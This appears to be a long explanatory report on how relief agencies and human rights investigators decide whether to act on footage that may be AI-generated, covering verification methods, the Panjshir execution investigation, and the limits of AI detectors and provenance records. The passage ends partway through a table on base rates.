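# Deciding Whether to Act on Possibly Fake Footage in Humanitarian and Human Rights Work

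## What decisions depend on whether footage is real?

Relief agencies, human rights organisations and United Nations investigators often learn of a disaster or an atrocity from photographs, videos and sound recordings that strangers made on their phones. Before relying on such material, they try to verify it, which means establishing what it shows, who made it, where and when, and whether anyone has altered it. Verification takes time, and it has become harder now that anyone can use AI tools to produce convincing video of events that never happened. The same tools have made it easier for governments and armed groups to dismiss genuine video as fake. So an organisation may have to decide what to do before it knows whether the footage is real.

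In an invented case, a relief coordinator receives a ninety-second video through a messaging app after three days of heavy rain. The caption names a village in a river valley. In the video, brown water covers the only road, several bodies lie on the bank, and men in army uniform turn people back at a barrier. The coordinator does not know who filmed it, and nobody in the village answers the phone. She has one team that could leave tonight. Researchers at a human rights group have the same video and must decide whether to accuse the army of trapping civilians.

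The coordinator and the researchers have the same video but rely on different parts of it. She needs to know that people in that village are cut off now. She could be wrong about the soldiers and still be right to send a boat. The researchers need to know that the men belong to the army, that they are stopping civilians from leaving, and that they have no good reason, such as a bridge about to collapse beyond the barrier. Confirming the place and date would answer most of the coordinator's question but leave most of theirs open.

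### Six decisions

Footage like this can bear on at least six decisions. The times in the table are illustrative judgements about the village, not measurements.

| Decision | Time available | Can the organisation undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending help | Hours | Partly. It can recall the team, but not the night another village spent waiting for it, or an injury on the road. |
| Warning civilians downstream | Minutes to hours | Barely. A correction reaches people who have already left home. |
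| Moving its own staff out | Hours | Mostly. Staff can return, though patients may have found the clinic shut in the meantime. |
| Appealing for money | Days | Partly. It can return or redirect donations; donors' trust is harder to restore. |
| Publishing a finding against the army | Days to weeks | Only on paper. A retraction does not reach everyone who read the accusation. |
| Referring the case to prosecutors | Weeks to months | Partly. It can withdraw or amend the file, but cannot protect a witness whose name has leaked. |

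In each of these decisions, the organisation can make a false alarm, by acting on footage that is fake or misread, or a miss, by failing to act on footage that is real. The relative seriousness of the two errors changes down the table. If the coordinator sends a boat to a village that is dry, she loses a night, some fuel and perhaps the chance to help somewhere else. If she keeps the boat at home and the village is under water, people may drown. For the rights group, a false accusation could be the worse error, since the army would cite it against every later finding. The group has more time to check than the coordinator does, unless a public accusation might get the barrier lifted, in which case each day of checking harms the people behind it.

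A coordinator who is still undecided at midnight has in practice decided not to send the team that night. She can sometimes take a smaller step first, such as sending two people with a boat and a satellite phone ahead of the full team. Similarly, the rights group can call on the army to let aid through and wait to assign blame until it knows more.

Warnings and staff movements carry a further risk because people deliberately forge or provoke them. In *Digital Dilemmas 2.0*, a podcast episode from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Laura Walker McDonald, who advises the ICRC on new technologies in conflict, describes text-message campaigns that gave civilians false information about evacuations. She also explains that the ICRC has a duty of care to its staff and may be unable to send a team if the risk to them rises. A fabricated clip of soldiers threatening aid workers could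 therefore stop relief from reaching the village even if nobody on the road meant any harm.

### Who has to decide

The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement has three parts. National Societies, such as the Kenya Red Cross, work in their own countries. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) supports them, mainly in disasters, and the ICRC works in armed conflicts. All of them depend on others to let them through. National Societies are also auxiliaries to the public authorities in the humanitarian field, as the IFRC sets out in *Navigating regulation, rights and societal resilience* (2026), but they remain bound to independence, impartiality and neutrality. In the village case, the Society works alongside the state whose soldiers are at the barrier it wants to pass. It has strong reasons to find out whether the road is open, but few to say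 publicly who is at fault if it is closed. McDonald takes a similar position for the ICRC, saying "it's not our job to say what the truth is."

United Nations relief agencies, such as the World Food Programme and UNICEF, face the coordinator's question on a larger scale. The UN Human Rights Council's commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions face the researchers' question. They are set up to establish what happened and who was responsible, and they usually have months to do so. Rights groups such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch face much the same question under more time pressure, because publicity may stop an ongoing abuse. These groups have little besides their credibility with which to influence governments.

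Independent archives such as Mnemonic, the organisation behind the Syrian Archive, collect and preserve recordings that may one day serve as evidence. An archive does not have to decide tonight whether the village video is genuine, and it can keep a doubtful file as long as it records the doubt. It must still copy the video quickly, even though a referral to prosecutors may be months away, because uploaders delete posts and platforms remove violent material.

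### What "real" can mean

Much of the confusion about footage comes from asking only whether it is real, and defining a few terms helps. Synthetic media are images, video or audio that someone has generated or altered with AI. The IFRC's *Glossary* (2026) defines a similar term, "synthetic content", which also includes text. A deepfake, in the narrower common sense, is a synthetic likeness of a real person. Open-source evidence is information anyone can lawfully obtain, such as social media videos and commercial satellite images, and it makes up much of the material investigators compare a clip against. Authenticity describes only the item itself, so an authentic video, meaning an unaltered recording of a real event, can still have a false caption or be misread by viewers.

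The village video could be in any of four conditions, and they call for different responses.

If the footage is AI-made, the coordinator can no longer use it as evidence that the village is flooded. She still can't assume the village is dry, because three days of rain may have cut it off anyway.

**Edited footage** is a real recording that someone has altered, perhaps by adding the soldiers or cutting the moment when they wave an ambulance through. Some edits are well-intentioned. Sam Gregory, executive director of WITNESS, which supports people documenting human rights abuses, described in a WITNESS interview how someone may use AI to make an image clearer, then a detection tool flags it and others use the result to deny the event.

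A **miscaptioned** recording is real but comes from another place or time. The IFRC calls this decontextualization. Its *From context to consequence* (2026) includes examples that BBC Media Action collected from young Rohingya men in the refugee camps of Bangladesh. People had reposted video of fires in camps as if it showed communal attacks in Tripura, India, and presented domestic ferries as boats carrying Rohingya to Indonesia. A miscaptioned flood video may be ten years old, or it may show a different village that needs help now.

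Some footage is **genuine but disputed**, meaning that it is authentic and correctly labelled but people reject it. The news agency AFP reported such a case during the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Viewers decided that a real video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu was AI-made because he seemed to have six fingers, and one post saying so drew nearly five million views (Chopra, 2026, *What's real anymore?*).

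Some of those viewers were presumably sincere. The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake because everybody knows fakes exist. In the village case, the army would gain this advantage. According to *Everyone's problem, no one's job* (2026) from CDAC Network, an alliance concerned with communication in crises, such dismissals also weaken the public's general ability to tell true from false.

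These conditions can overlap. A community member in China told IFRC researchers that people had fed old photographs of the Nepal earthquake into GPT and added current text, because online views bring in money. An authentic recording can also mislead. The IFRC describes a viral video in which a militia commander in South Sudan wore a jacket with the South Sudan Red Cross logo. The jacket was not evidence that the Society worked with his militia.

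### Harmful information as an operational problem

The IFRC's *World Disasters Report 2026* (2026), which draws on some 60 organisations, gives the fullest recent account of how false material affects aid work. It describes harmful information as a de facto humanitarian crisis and "an operational and strategic challenge". Its broad definition covers any information with the potential to cause or contribute to harm, including true information spread in order to hurt people. The introduction, *At crisis point* (2026), contrasts this with the IFRC's 2005 report, which treated information as a form of aid and focused mainly on people who had too little of it. The main concern now is whether the information is reliable.

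False claims can disrupt aid work by changing how people treat aid workers. During the 2024 protests in Kenya, a single tweet falsely alleged that Kenya Red Cross vehicles were carrying politicians. Attacks on vehicles followed and disrupted first aid. The IFRC (2026) reported that rumours of poisoned food in South Sudan led people to avoid aid and brought threats against local Red Cross staff, temporarily interrupting operations.

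Libya is the example closest to the village. Libyan journalists and rights defenders reported that internet shutdowns, broken connections and unchecked falsehoods together delayed life-saving help and raised the number of casualties in the 2023 floods, according to staff of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, in the IFRC's chapter on regulation. The Access Now staff give no figure for the delay or the additional deaths, and the effect of the falsehoods would be hard to separate from that of the shutdowns.

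This evidence is mostly testimony from the affected organisations, and the cases from National Societies largely concern rumours about the agencies themselves. It supports the claim that false information can halt a relief operation, but it is a weaker basis for estimating how often an agency misjudges a video it is considering acting on, which is the problem the coordinator faces.

The explanation of why agencies cope badly does apply to the coordinator. Charlotte Lindsey Curtet, the report's lead author, told a panel convened by CDAC Network that the sector still treats harmful information as a communications problem when it is a risk to the whole response. An agency can't leave such a risk to its communications team, because it needs a budget, a place in security planning and someone responsible for it. The IFRC also found that organisations have no shared protocol for handling rumours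 and disinformation, and it wants agencies to make preparedness a core function, with trained teams and standard tools. Without these arrangements, the coordinator may have nobody to ring at night about a doubtful clip, and the agency in the next office may reach the opposite conclusion about the same clip.

### How much AI material fact-checkers meet

How suspicious she should be depends partly on the base rate, the share of fakes among the kind of clips she receives. Nobody has measured that rate, and the closest figures, which come from fact-checkers, vary a good deal.

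The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) polls a network of fact-checking organisations every month. In March 2026, the first full month of the Iran war, 34 of them published 1,690 articles, of which 338, or 20%, concerned content made or manipulated with AI. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) reports that this equalled the record set in January. The war accounted for 39% of all the articles, but the 20% covers every topic, including the Hungarian election campaign. By June the war's share had fallen to 1%, while AI content made up 15% of that month's 1,361 articles. That was four percentage points more than in May, a rise that EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes largely to AI-generated videos of football fans. The share of AI content clearly follows the news. *What's the harm?* (2026), published in October by the British charity Full Fact, gives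 a higher figure, with AI-generated false content making up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

Estimates for conflict alone are impressions from practitioners who see a great deal of this material, not counts. Gregory said that AI content had grown within a year from a small percentage of what fact-checkers deal with to "potentially" a majority in the current Middle East conflicts. On 4 March, Shayan Sardarizadeh of the BBC's verification team, BBC Verify, suggested that the Iran war might already have broken the record for viral AI-generated videos and images, according to EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*.

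A lower number comes from X, where users can attach explanatory "Community Notes" to posts. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* (2026) found that 7–8% of notes written over two months referred to AI, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 US election. According to the analysis, a mention does not prove that anyone used AI, and some notes may wrongly dismiss true content. The search terms also included "bot" and "bots", which would catch complaints about automated accounts, so the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves.

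All these figures describe material that somebody already thought worth checking or disputing, so they probably overstate the share of fakes in an ordinary inbox. *Ballistic Fakes*, a study by the Israel Internet Association (ISOC-IL), analysed 592 fact-checks from 50 organisations on the earlier Israel–Iran war. Most of the false content exaggerated military power and relatively little focused on victims, The Jerusalem Post reported. The share of fakes could be lower for clips like one of a flooded village with bodies on the bank, or higher if disaster footage earns its makers money, as the account from China suggests.

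WITNESS also runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which takes on high-stakes disputed items. Gregory says a third of its cases involve the liar's dividend or plausible deniability, where someone denies that an event occurred and leaves others to prove that it did. People bring the force their hardest cases, so the proportion will not hold for footage in general. But if the coordinator hears that the village video is AI-made, she should ask who is saying so, and particularly whether it is the army.

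## How do investigators check a video or photograph?

The coordinator can learn something about motives from who disputes the village video, but somebody has to check the video itself to find out whether the road is under water. Human rights investigators have a fairly standard way of doing this, set out in the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020). OHCHR, the UN human rights office, published it with the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley after more than 150 consultations with experts.

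The two bodies wanted online material to stand up in courts and commissions of inquiry, so parts of the method are too demanding for a relief office at night. Gisela Pérez de Acha (2026), in *The Need for an OSINT [open-source intelligence] Protocol for Journalists*, also finds the method of little use to reporters on deadline, mainly because of its legal record-keeping. The basic checks on place, date and origin are the same for everyone, so the coordinator could still use them.

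### The investigation cycle

The Berkeley Protocol has six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis.

If the rights group takes on the village video, its researchers first search for other posts about the valley in every language people there use, and they log their search terms so that others can repeat the search. They also try different spellings and abbreviations. *Digital Verification and its Discontents* (Lyndon and Nyarko, 2022) describes searching for Colombian and Bolivian roads under "cra." as well as "carrera". Even a good search will give lopsided results, because people without phones post nothing and women who share a phone with male relatives may avoid sensitive subjects.

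Before saving a post, investigators quickly judge whether it is relevant to the case, plausible at first glance, safe to download and likely to disappear. If it may disappear, they save the best copy they have and look for a better one afterwards.

Investigators collecting footage for use in court should save at least the web address, the page's source code and a capture of the full page, not just a screenshot. They should also compute a hash, a string of characters derived from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British group that investigates abuses through open sources, gives every item it archives a hash and publishes it with a time stamp, according to CIR's *Methodology*. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the archive took it, but not what happened to the file earlier. Archivists also call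 this narrower property "authenticity", which can mislead people who want to know whether the recording was genuine.

To preserve a file, investigators keep one untouched copy, work on duplicates and record everyone who handles the file. They then verify the material and analyse it, which includes working out what is still missing. In practice they repeat the cycle several times, because checking one clip often turns up others of the same event.

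### What each check can rule out

The Berkeley Protocol divides verification into analysis of the source, the file and the content. Amnesty International's *An open source methodology for mapping tear gas misuse* describes how the organization's Digital Verification Corps, a network of trained volunteers at universities around the world, gathered and checked 500 videos of security forces apparently misusing tear gas. The volunteers asked where each video first appeared, who shared it, when and where it was filmed, and what else supported it. Most of these checks are better at ruling out an explanation than at confirming one.

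Researchers usually start with a reverse image search. They take clear frames from the video and submit them to search engines such as Google, Yandex and TinEye to look for the same or similar pictures. If a frame turns up on a page from 2019, the video does not show this week's flood. A search that finds no match is much weaker evidence that the video is recent. Lyndon and Nyarko, who worked on the tear-gas project, used several engines, flipped images and changed their resolution, and still found that the results favoured the global North. A newly generated AI video will also have no older copy to find.

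Tracing the earliest copy has a similar limit, because people may have passed the file around private groups before anyone posted it. Investigators should therefore write "first copy found online" rather than "first copy online". The village video came through a messaging app and may have no public history, so the coordinator would do better to ask the sender who sent it to them and work back from there.

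An investigator who reaches the person who filmed the footage can test several explanations in one conversation by asking what was behind the camera, what happened next, and whether they still have the original file. When someone sends footage directly, Amnesty considers whether it or a peer organisation knows the sender, how accurate their past reports were, how close they were to the event, and how they got the footage. Someone who merely forwarded the clip will struggle with questions about the scene, but a real witness may also be too frightened to answer. Contacting witnesses carelessly can expose them to the people they filmed.

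*Strengthening Atrocity Cases with Digital Open Source Investigations*, an Articles of War piece by Alexa Koenig and Lindsay Freeman, who helped lead work on the Protocol, gives an example of what can happen when a video's source is unknown. In 2014, a video that appeared to show a Syrian boy rescuing a girl under gunfire spread around the world. A BBC reporter said that her team could not confirm it came from Aleppo but that it was "definitely" from Syria. A Norwegian filmmaker had staged it in Malta, on a former *Gladiator* set. Many of the reporters who declined to run the video did so because they could not verify its source. Checking the file for tampering might not have helped them, since it was an ordinary recording of actors.

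Technical analysis starts with metadata, the information a device stores in a file, such as the time, the type of device and sometimes the coordinates. Metadata that doesn't match the caption is a warning. But nearly all social media platforms strip metadata from uploads, a camera's clock can be wrong, and anyone with the right software can rewrite the fields. Platforms also re-encode video, which can change the frame rate. In the Columbia Journalism Review's interview collection *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes*, Malachy Browne of the New York Times says that investigators working without the original footage can miss a detonation for this reason. Technical analysis also includes detectors and provenance records, which have their own problems.

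**Geolocation** matches what is visible in the frame, such as a ridge, a shopfront or a bend in the road, with satellite images and street-level photographs. A firm match rules out every other place, so it can expose footage from one war that is presented as coming from another. The volunteers had to train themselves to ignore the violence and study the background. They followed up one station sign by checking Hong Kong's subway stops one by one, and Nigerian team members recognised streets in Abuja that others would have taken far longer to find. They never located some clips, even after several people had spent hours on them. AI can suggest places to look. *Uncovering AI's Human Cost*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), reports that Google's AI Mode did best when Bellingcat, an investigative group, tested 24 language models on photographs, but that the testers still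 wanted a person to confirm the answer.

Investigators can then narrow down when the footage was recorded, which is called **chronolocation**. Older satellite images may show that a building in the video did not exist before March, which rules out any earlier date. Tools such as SunCalc give the sun's position for a chosen place and date, so the direction and length of a shadow indicate the hour. Shadows are much less useful for telling neighbouring days apart, because the sun takes almost the same path, but weather records can help. If a video shows dry streets and the records show a storm, either the claimed date or the claimed place is probably wrong.

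Both methods are hard to apply to the village. After three days of rain there may be no shadows, and the water covers the road and perhaps other landmarks that an analyst would look for on a map, though the outline of the hills may still be visible. A driver who knows the valley might identify the location in a minute, and Lyndon and Nyarko call local knowledge the most useful resource in verification.

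When CIR calls footage "verified," it means only that investigators have confirmed the place and date with a high degree of confidence. They sometimes also establish who did what to whom, but often cannot.

### An execution in Panjshir, checked from start to finish

*Systematic and Summary* (2022), by CIR's Afghanistan project, Afghan Witness, gives a fuller example. On 13 September 2022, a Taliban spokesman announced that 40 resistance fighters had died in an operation in Panjshir province. Around the same time, videos appeared online of Taliban fighters shooting bound and blindfolded men on a mountainside. Taliban supporters posted them in celebration, and opponents posted them as proof of a crime.

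Two of the videos show the shooting. One, filmed over a gunman's shoulder, has a cut 23 seconds in. Another man filmed the other from about 20 metres to the left, without a break. The analysts used the gunfire to line up the two videos. In the unbroken video, the men fire for about 20 seconds, pause for 19 and fire a second burst, which matches the shots heard after the cut in the other video. The comparison showed that the cut had removed eight seconds, which the unbroken video includes. Afghan Witness could not establish who made the cut or why. Someone may have wanted a shorter clip, or a man walking past may have blocked the lens.

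The analysts matched dark markings on the ground and features of the ridge with Google Earth, and placed the scene on a mountaintop in the Pochaveh Valley. In a video of the aftermath, a fighter names the surrounding area, Dara-e-Hazara. Afghan Witness describes this geolocation as confident.

Investigators estimated the time of day from the light. During the shooting, the ground is in the shadow of the ridge while the higher slopes are in sun, so the sun must have been very low. It rises there just after 05:30 in September. In the aftermath videos, the men stand in sunlight and cast long shadows to the north-west, which suggests that these videos were filmed between 07:00 and 08:00 and that the shooting happened slightly earlier.

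The killings happened no later than 12 September, the date of the earliest post the analysts found. The earliest possible date is less certain. Videos posted in mid-August show resistance fighters firing from a position about two kilometres away. A video posted on 13 September shows Taliban fighters at that position, including some the analysts recognised from the execution site. The killings therefore probably took place between mid-August and 12 September, and the Taliban's announcement fits the end of that period.

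Afghan Witness then tried to connect the group to other deaths. A video of captives marching up the mountain shows six bound men. Five match the men in the execution videos, and a photograph shows the sixth dead alongside two others. Another video shows those two alive, being interrogated by a man the analysts identified as one of the gunmen. Similar comparisons linked the group to two more dead men, said to be father and son, bringing the total to ten.

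Afghan Witness's stated confidence varies with the evidence. It describes the group as "clearly responsible" for the five deaths on camera and "highly likely" to be responsible for the other five. It could not geolocate or verify the images of a further 17 men with bound hands and 30 other bodies, although it found no older copies of the images. It also could not explain why the sixth captive was missing from the execution video. Its executive summary makes a slightly stronger claim about responsibility, that the evidence "conclusively" links the group to all ten executions. Much of the link to the five deaths not shown on camera depends on recognising particular fighters across clips, and the Berkeley Protocol cautions that untrained people make mistakes when identifying individuals from images.

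Amnesty International examined the same killings separately for *Your Sons Are in the Mountains* (2023). Its researchers interviewed 29 people from Panjshir and analysed 61 photographs and videos connected with abuses in the province. Interviewees named all six men on the march. A witness said nine people died on the mountain, and Amnesty reported "at least six people, and possibly nine". According to the accompanying press release, *Afghanistan* (2023), Amnesty's analysts also concluded from the light that the shooting probably happened in the hours soon after sunrise.

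The two investigations agree closely on the time, but both used the Taliban's own footage of the same event, so a flaw in it could have misled both teams. The witnesses add more because their knowledge did not come only from the clips. They could also identify the dead men and say that they had surrendered, which investigators could not have learned from the terrain and shadows in the footage.

### What AI changes

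Investigators use geolocation to find where a scene was by matching it to a real place. A match also used to give some assurance that a camera had recorded the scene, because a convincing landscape was so hard to invent. Three WITNESS staff members argue that AI is undermining that assurance, in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*. When they wrote, shortly after the release of the video generator Sora 2, generated scenes still tended to get the details of real places wrong, but the staff members expected this to change. By the 2026 Iran war, AI images and videos were "often indistinguishable from authentic footage", according to Amnesty International's *Inside Amnesty's Crisis Evidence Lab*.

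In June 2025, Iranian state media circulated what looked like security-camera footage of an Israeli strike on a street in Tajrish, in Tehran. Some fact-checkers and forensic experts called the video genuine, and one investigator worked out the exact coordinates of two strikes. Specialists using AI detection tools noticed blurred patches and thought that motorcycles and pedestrians reacted strangely to the blast. The video's authenticity remains unresolved, but nobody disputes that the strikes happened. An investigator could therefore be right about the place and the event but wrong about the video, which matters a great deal if the video is the only evidence for another claim, such as who was standing in the street.

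Henk van Ess, who builds verification tools, told CJR that hybrid images, in which someone has altered a small part of a real photograph, are the hardest to spot. His example is a genuine picture of an atrocity with one badge changed on a soldier's uniform. The place, shadows, weather and bodies would all check out because they are real, but the badge would identify the wrong perpetrator.

If someone had altered the uniforms in the village video in this way, the rights group would accuse the wrong force. Geolocating the video does not show that everything in the frame is real, so the group's researchers need separate evidence for the uniforms, such as another video of the barrier or a villager who spoke to the soldiers.

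Chatbots can make hybrids more convincing. WITNESS staff took a news photograph of a rescue after the 2024 floods in Spain, added an Arabic street sign, put some of the figures in military clothing and removed the words "Guardia Civil" from a jacket. Google's Gemini placed the scene in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake. The staff also edited a photograph of a burned-out shopping mall in Kut, Iraq, to show it intact, and added a false time stamp from after the fire. Gemini treated the shadows and street activity as support for the time stamp, and mentioned the fire only when asked whether the building still looked like that. These were single trials on models from 2025, and some later attempts gave better answers. That variability is a problem for investigators, who need a check that a colleague can repeat with the same result.

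The satellite images that investigators compare footage against can also be faked or withheld. In July 2026, Google added image generation to Google Earth, which let people make false satellite images, and withdrew it quickly after journalists and others objected. The satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026.

Investigators have changed their starting point in response. Hadi Al Khatib, who founded the Syrian Archive, told CJR that "first we disbelieve what's happening online" until his team has collected information from different sources. He said the team didn't work this way when it began in Syria in 2011, because there was much less disinformation and no comparable supply of fake imagery. He was describing an archive's practice, and a relief agency that followed the same rule would do nothing for as long as the village had only one video,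 however likely it was that people there needed help.

### Why several recordings are better than one

An analyst who inspects a single file looks for mistakes that the forger may have avoided, but each additional recording gives the forger more to get right. Faking the Panjshir execution would have required two videos that agreed on the rhythm of the gunfire, the positions of the men, the shape of the ridge and the edge of the shadow, followed by a march and an aftermath with the same people in the same clothes. A separate recording can also expose an edit, as it did with the eight missing seconds.

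Comparing recordings only works if they are independent. Ten accounts reposting one clip count as one piece of evidence, as do three crops of the same video. AI tools may also let one person produce several apparent angles of an invented scene. Investigators should ask whether different people made the recordings on different devices, and preferably whether those people would have had reason to contradict one another. The two Panjshir cameramen belonged to the same group, so the footage is weaker in this respect than it looks, though it is hard to see why the Taliban's supporters would have spread a forgery that incriminated their own side.

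Investigators may have fewer recordings to compare in future. Alison Killing of the Financial Times told CJR that there was a lot of footage of any given incident in Syria and Ukraine but far less in Gaza and Iran, partly because people have realised how dangerous such footage is to those who commit abuses. When only one clip exists, investigators have to look for other evidence, such as testimony or physical traces. Pérez de Acha recalls that in 2017 Bellingcat located an execution site where satellite images showed what seemed to be bloodstains. She would treat such a finding as a lead and look for a witness or someone who could analyse the stains.

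### Why "no sign of AI" does not mean real

When investigators find nothing wrong with a file, it may be genuine or a fake they failed to detect. How much they have learned depends on the share of fakes they usually catch. Suppose that 20 of every 100 clips reaching the rights group are AI-made, and that an analyst spots half of those and never wrongly flags a real one. She passes 90 clips, of which 10 are fake, so the chance that a clip she passes is fake is about 11%, down from 20% before she inspected it. If better generators mean that she spots only two of the 20, she passes 98 clips, of which 18 are fake. The chance is then about 18%, so she has learned almost nothing from inspecting the clip.

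The result would also show only whether AI was used. It would not reveal that a flood video was ten years old or that a scene was staged with actors in Malta.

A single fact can prove a video fake, such as a copy that predates the event or a building that no longer stood on the claimed date, but no single fact can prove a video real. Even if investigators match the hills, weather and uniforms to the claimed place and time, someone can still suggest that a skilled forger matched them too. Imogen Piper, a visual forensics reporter at the Washington Post, told CJR that she worries less about showing people that something is synthetic than about showing them that something is real.

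In Articles of War, Koenig and Freeman advise investigators to test a conclusion by trying to refute it. Investigators who believe a video shows Aleppo should try to prove that it does not, and keep several explanations open while they work. For the village, the researchers would look for other valleys with the same outline of hills, search for older floods there, and ask whether the men at the barrier could belong to a militia in similar uniforms. If each attempt fails, they can say which alternatives they excluded and publish the coordinates and matching stills, as Afghan Witness did, so that people who doubt the video can repeat the work.

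## What can AI detectors and provenance records settle?

Before accusing the army, the rights group's researchers have to rule out that AI made or altered the village video. Two kinds of software can give a quick answer to that question. A detector examines the pictures or sound and estimates whether AI generated them. The other kind looks for a provenance record, which is information about a file's origin that a camera, editing program or AI generator has attached to the file or embedded in it. The coordinator can use both at midnight, so she needs to know how far she can rely on them.

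### How detectors work and where they break down

Most detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of real and AI-made material to detect statistical differences between the two, such as in the fine texture of a frame or in how things move between frames. The detector gives each new file a score, and the developer or user chooses the score above which it flags a file as AI-made. A lower cut-off catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings.

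These differences are faint, and ordinary sharing can destroy them. Messaging apps and platforms may compress a video each time someone sends or posts it, discarding the detail that the detector needs. The coordinator's copy has been through at least one such app.

WITNESS launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 because many journalists and rights defenders had no reliable detectors. When one of them submits a suspicious item, forensic experts run their own tools on it and examine the results, and WITNESS explains the findings in a form that a fact-checker can use. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes that year's cases, several of which resemble the material that reaches a relief office.

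In June 2025, the Force received a clip of Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran. Someone had made it by filming a monitor that was playing security-camera footage. Filming the screen lost the original's metadata and obscured the traces that detectors look for. The clip and a video of the bombing of Evin prison posed another problem, because many detectors analyse faces and have little to work with in footage of explosions, fires or night operations. These detectors would also struggle with the village video if the men at the barrier are far from the camera.

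Detectors also flag genuine footage as AI-made. In Georgia, a detector wrongly flagged a video presented as evidence in a case against protesters. The Force's experts found that the tool had reacted to blurred sections and to a red circle that an editor had drawn around a key area. Rights groups often blur faces to protect people, which could cause the same error.

Audio is even harder to analyze. Background noise and overlapping voices hide signs of manipulation, and tools do worse in languages missing from their training data, which in the Force's cases included Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic dialects. Experts who did not speak the language could not tell when the tool was wrong. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) describes a walkie-talkie conversation from the war in Sudan that detectors failed on because radio sound occupies different frequencies from their training recordings.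 In a case from Ghana, dark skin and heavy compression together hindered the analysis of a politician's video. Experts had noticed that popular training sets consist largely of white faces.

Human experts can catch some of these errors, but they can't always watch the footage. When a human rights group submitted extremely graphic footage, some of the Force's experts chose not to watch it and relied on the tools alone. Several tools agreed, which was reassuring, but tools trained on similar data may make the same errors.

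The better tools work under good conditions, but access to them matters too. Force experts found it easy to analyse a deepfake that showed a former adviser to Ukraine's president speaking straight to the camera with clear sound. When journalists in Mexico ran an original photograph and a manipulated version through several public detectors, the results conflicted, and one detector flagged the original. The Force's teams, using stronger tools, established which was the fake.

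### How often detectors fail

WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, a 2025 brief covering roughly the Force's first two years, reports that some of the most advanced tools failed to give reliable results in 36% of the cases it analysed. The experts most often blamed low quality and compression, citing them in 39% of cases. In a third of cases they used other methods, such as checking metadata or tracing the accounts involved.

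The brief does not give the number of cases. All its percentages fit a total of 64, but this is an inference, as WITNESS has not published the total. An early GIJN account reports that the pilot received dozens of clips and investigated six cases in depth, which also suggests a small sample. WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, a form for prospective members, says that the Force takes "some of the most difficult" cases. Nearly two-thirds of the cases were audio and 31% were video. The 36% therefore comes from a few dozen hard cases, mostly audio, and would be a poor estimate of how often a detector fails on flood videos.

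The other figure in circulation comes from Sam Gregory of WITNESS, who told an IFRC panel in March 2026 that detectors are about 85–90% accurate "even in the best of circumstances", meaning with high-quality files, preferably in a major language. His figure is a practitioner's summary and does not separate the fakes a tool misses from the genuine recordings it wrongly flags.

### A test on crisis video

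*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a benchmark that measured those two errors on crisis footage. The researchers collected 1,830 short clips of real wars, disasters and other public events. They gave the first frame of each clip, with a description, to nine video generators, which invented what happened next. A hoaxer could do the same with a news photograph. The researchers saved the resulting 16,056 fakes in the same video format as the real clips so that detectors could not tell them apart by file type.

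The team tested seven conventional detectors and measured how often each gave a fake a higher score than a real clip. Random guessing would score 50%. In earlier public tests, the detectors had scored between 68% and 99%. On the crisis clips, their average ranged from 44% to 57%, depending on the generator. When set to wrongly flag only 5% of real clips, the detectors caught between 3% and 8% of the fakes.

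General-purpose AI models did little better. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, averaging 63% accuracy across real and fake clips. GPT-5.5 labelled almost everything real, so it recognised more than 99% of the real clips but caught fewer than 5% of the fakes.

Skyra, a model trained specifically to detect AI video, first appeared to do better, scoring around 69%. The researchers then noticed that it tended to flag clips ending at exactly 5.00 seconds. When they labelled the same frames with numbers instead of times, its score fell to about 55%. Much of its apparent skill had come from the length of the clips, which a hoaxer could change by trimming.

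The team also simulated the effects of sharing a video by compressing some of the clips, halving their resolution, reducing the frame rate and adding an invented news badge. Detectors trained specifically on AI video had caught 46% of the fakes on average, but caught 1.4% after these changes. They still flagged about 7% of the real clips, according to the published averages. That is about five times the rate for fakes, so a flag was now evidence that a clip was real. On compressed clips, adding the badge alone cut the catch rate from 30% to 14%.

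People were not a reliable substitute for detectors. Twenty reviewers spotted 60% of the fakes, but they also judged real clips to be generated 23% of the time. Disaster footage often looks strange, so a coordinator who judges by appearance could dismiss footage of a real flood.

Liang and colleagues tested only published research models, while the Force's teams have their own tools and combine them with other methods. The fakes were also unusually hard for the specially trained models because each began with a genuine frame. With one generator, those models caught 71% of clips made from a text description alone, compared with 43% of clips that started from a real picture. The test clips were silent and at most 15 seconds long, so a ninety-second video with sound would give an analyst more to examine. Even so, a compressed clip of a flood is much closer to these test conditions than to Gregory's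 best circumstances.

The same caution applies to the caption. *CrisisFake*, a September 2026 benchmark for disaster posts, includes posts that people wrote and AI proofread, as well as posts that AI wrote from verified facts. A villager might well use a chatbot to write a clear appeal in a second language. *CrisisFake* therefore treats trust in a post as a matter of weighing evidence, because knowing who or what wrote it isn't enough to decide.

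### What a flag tells the coordinator

Suppose she has a detector at the lower end of Gregory's range, which catches 85% of fakes and clears 85% of real recordings. If it flags a video, the chance that the video is fake also depends on the share of fakes among the clips she receives, so it is not necessarily 85%. The figures below are illustrative, and "real" means only that AI did not make the clip.

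| Out of 1,000 clips | If 10% are fake | If 60% are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 85 of 100 | 510 of 600 |
| Real clips flagged | 135 of 900 | 60 of 400 |
| **Chance that a flagged clip is fake** | 85 ÷ 220 = 0.39 | 510 ÷ 570 = 0.89 |
| Real clips cleared | 765 | 340 |
| Fakes cleared | 15 | 90 |
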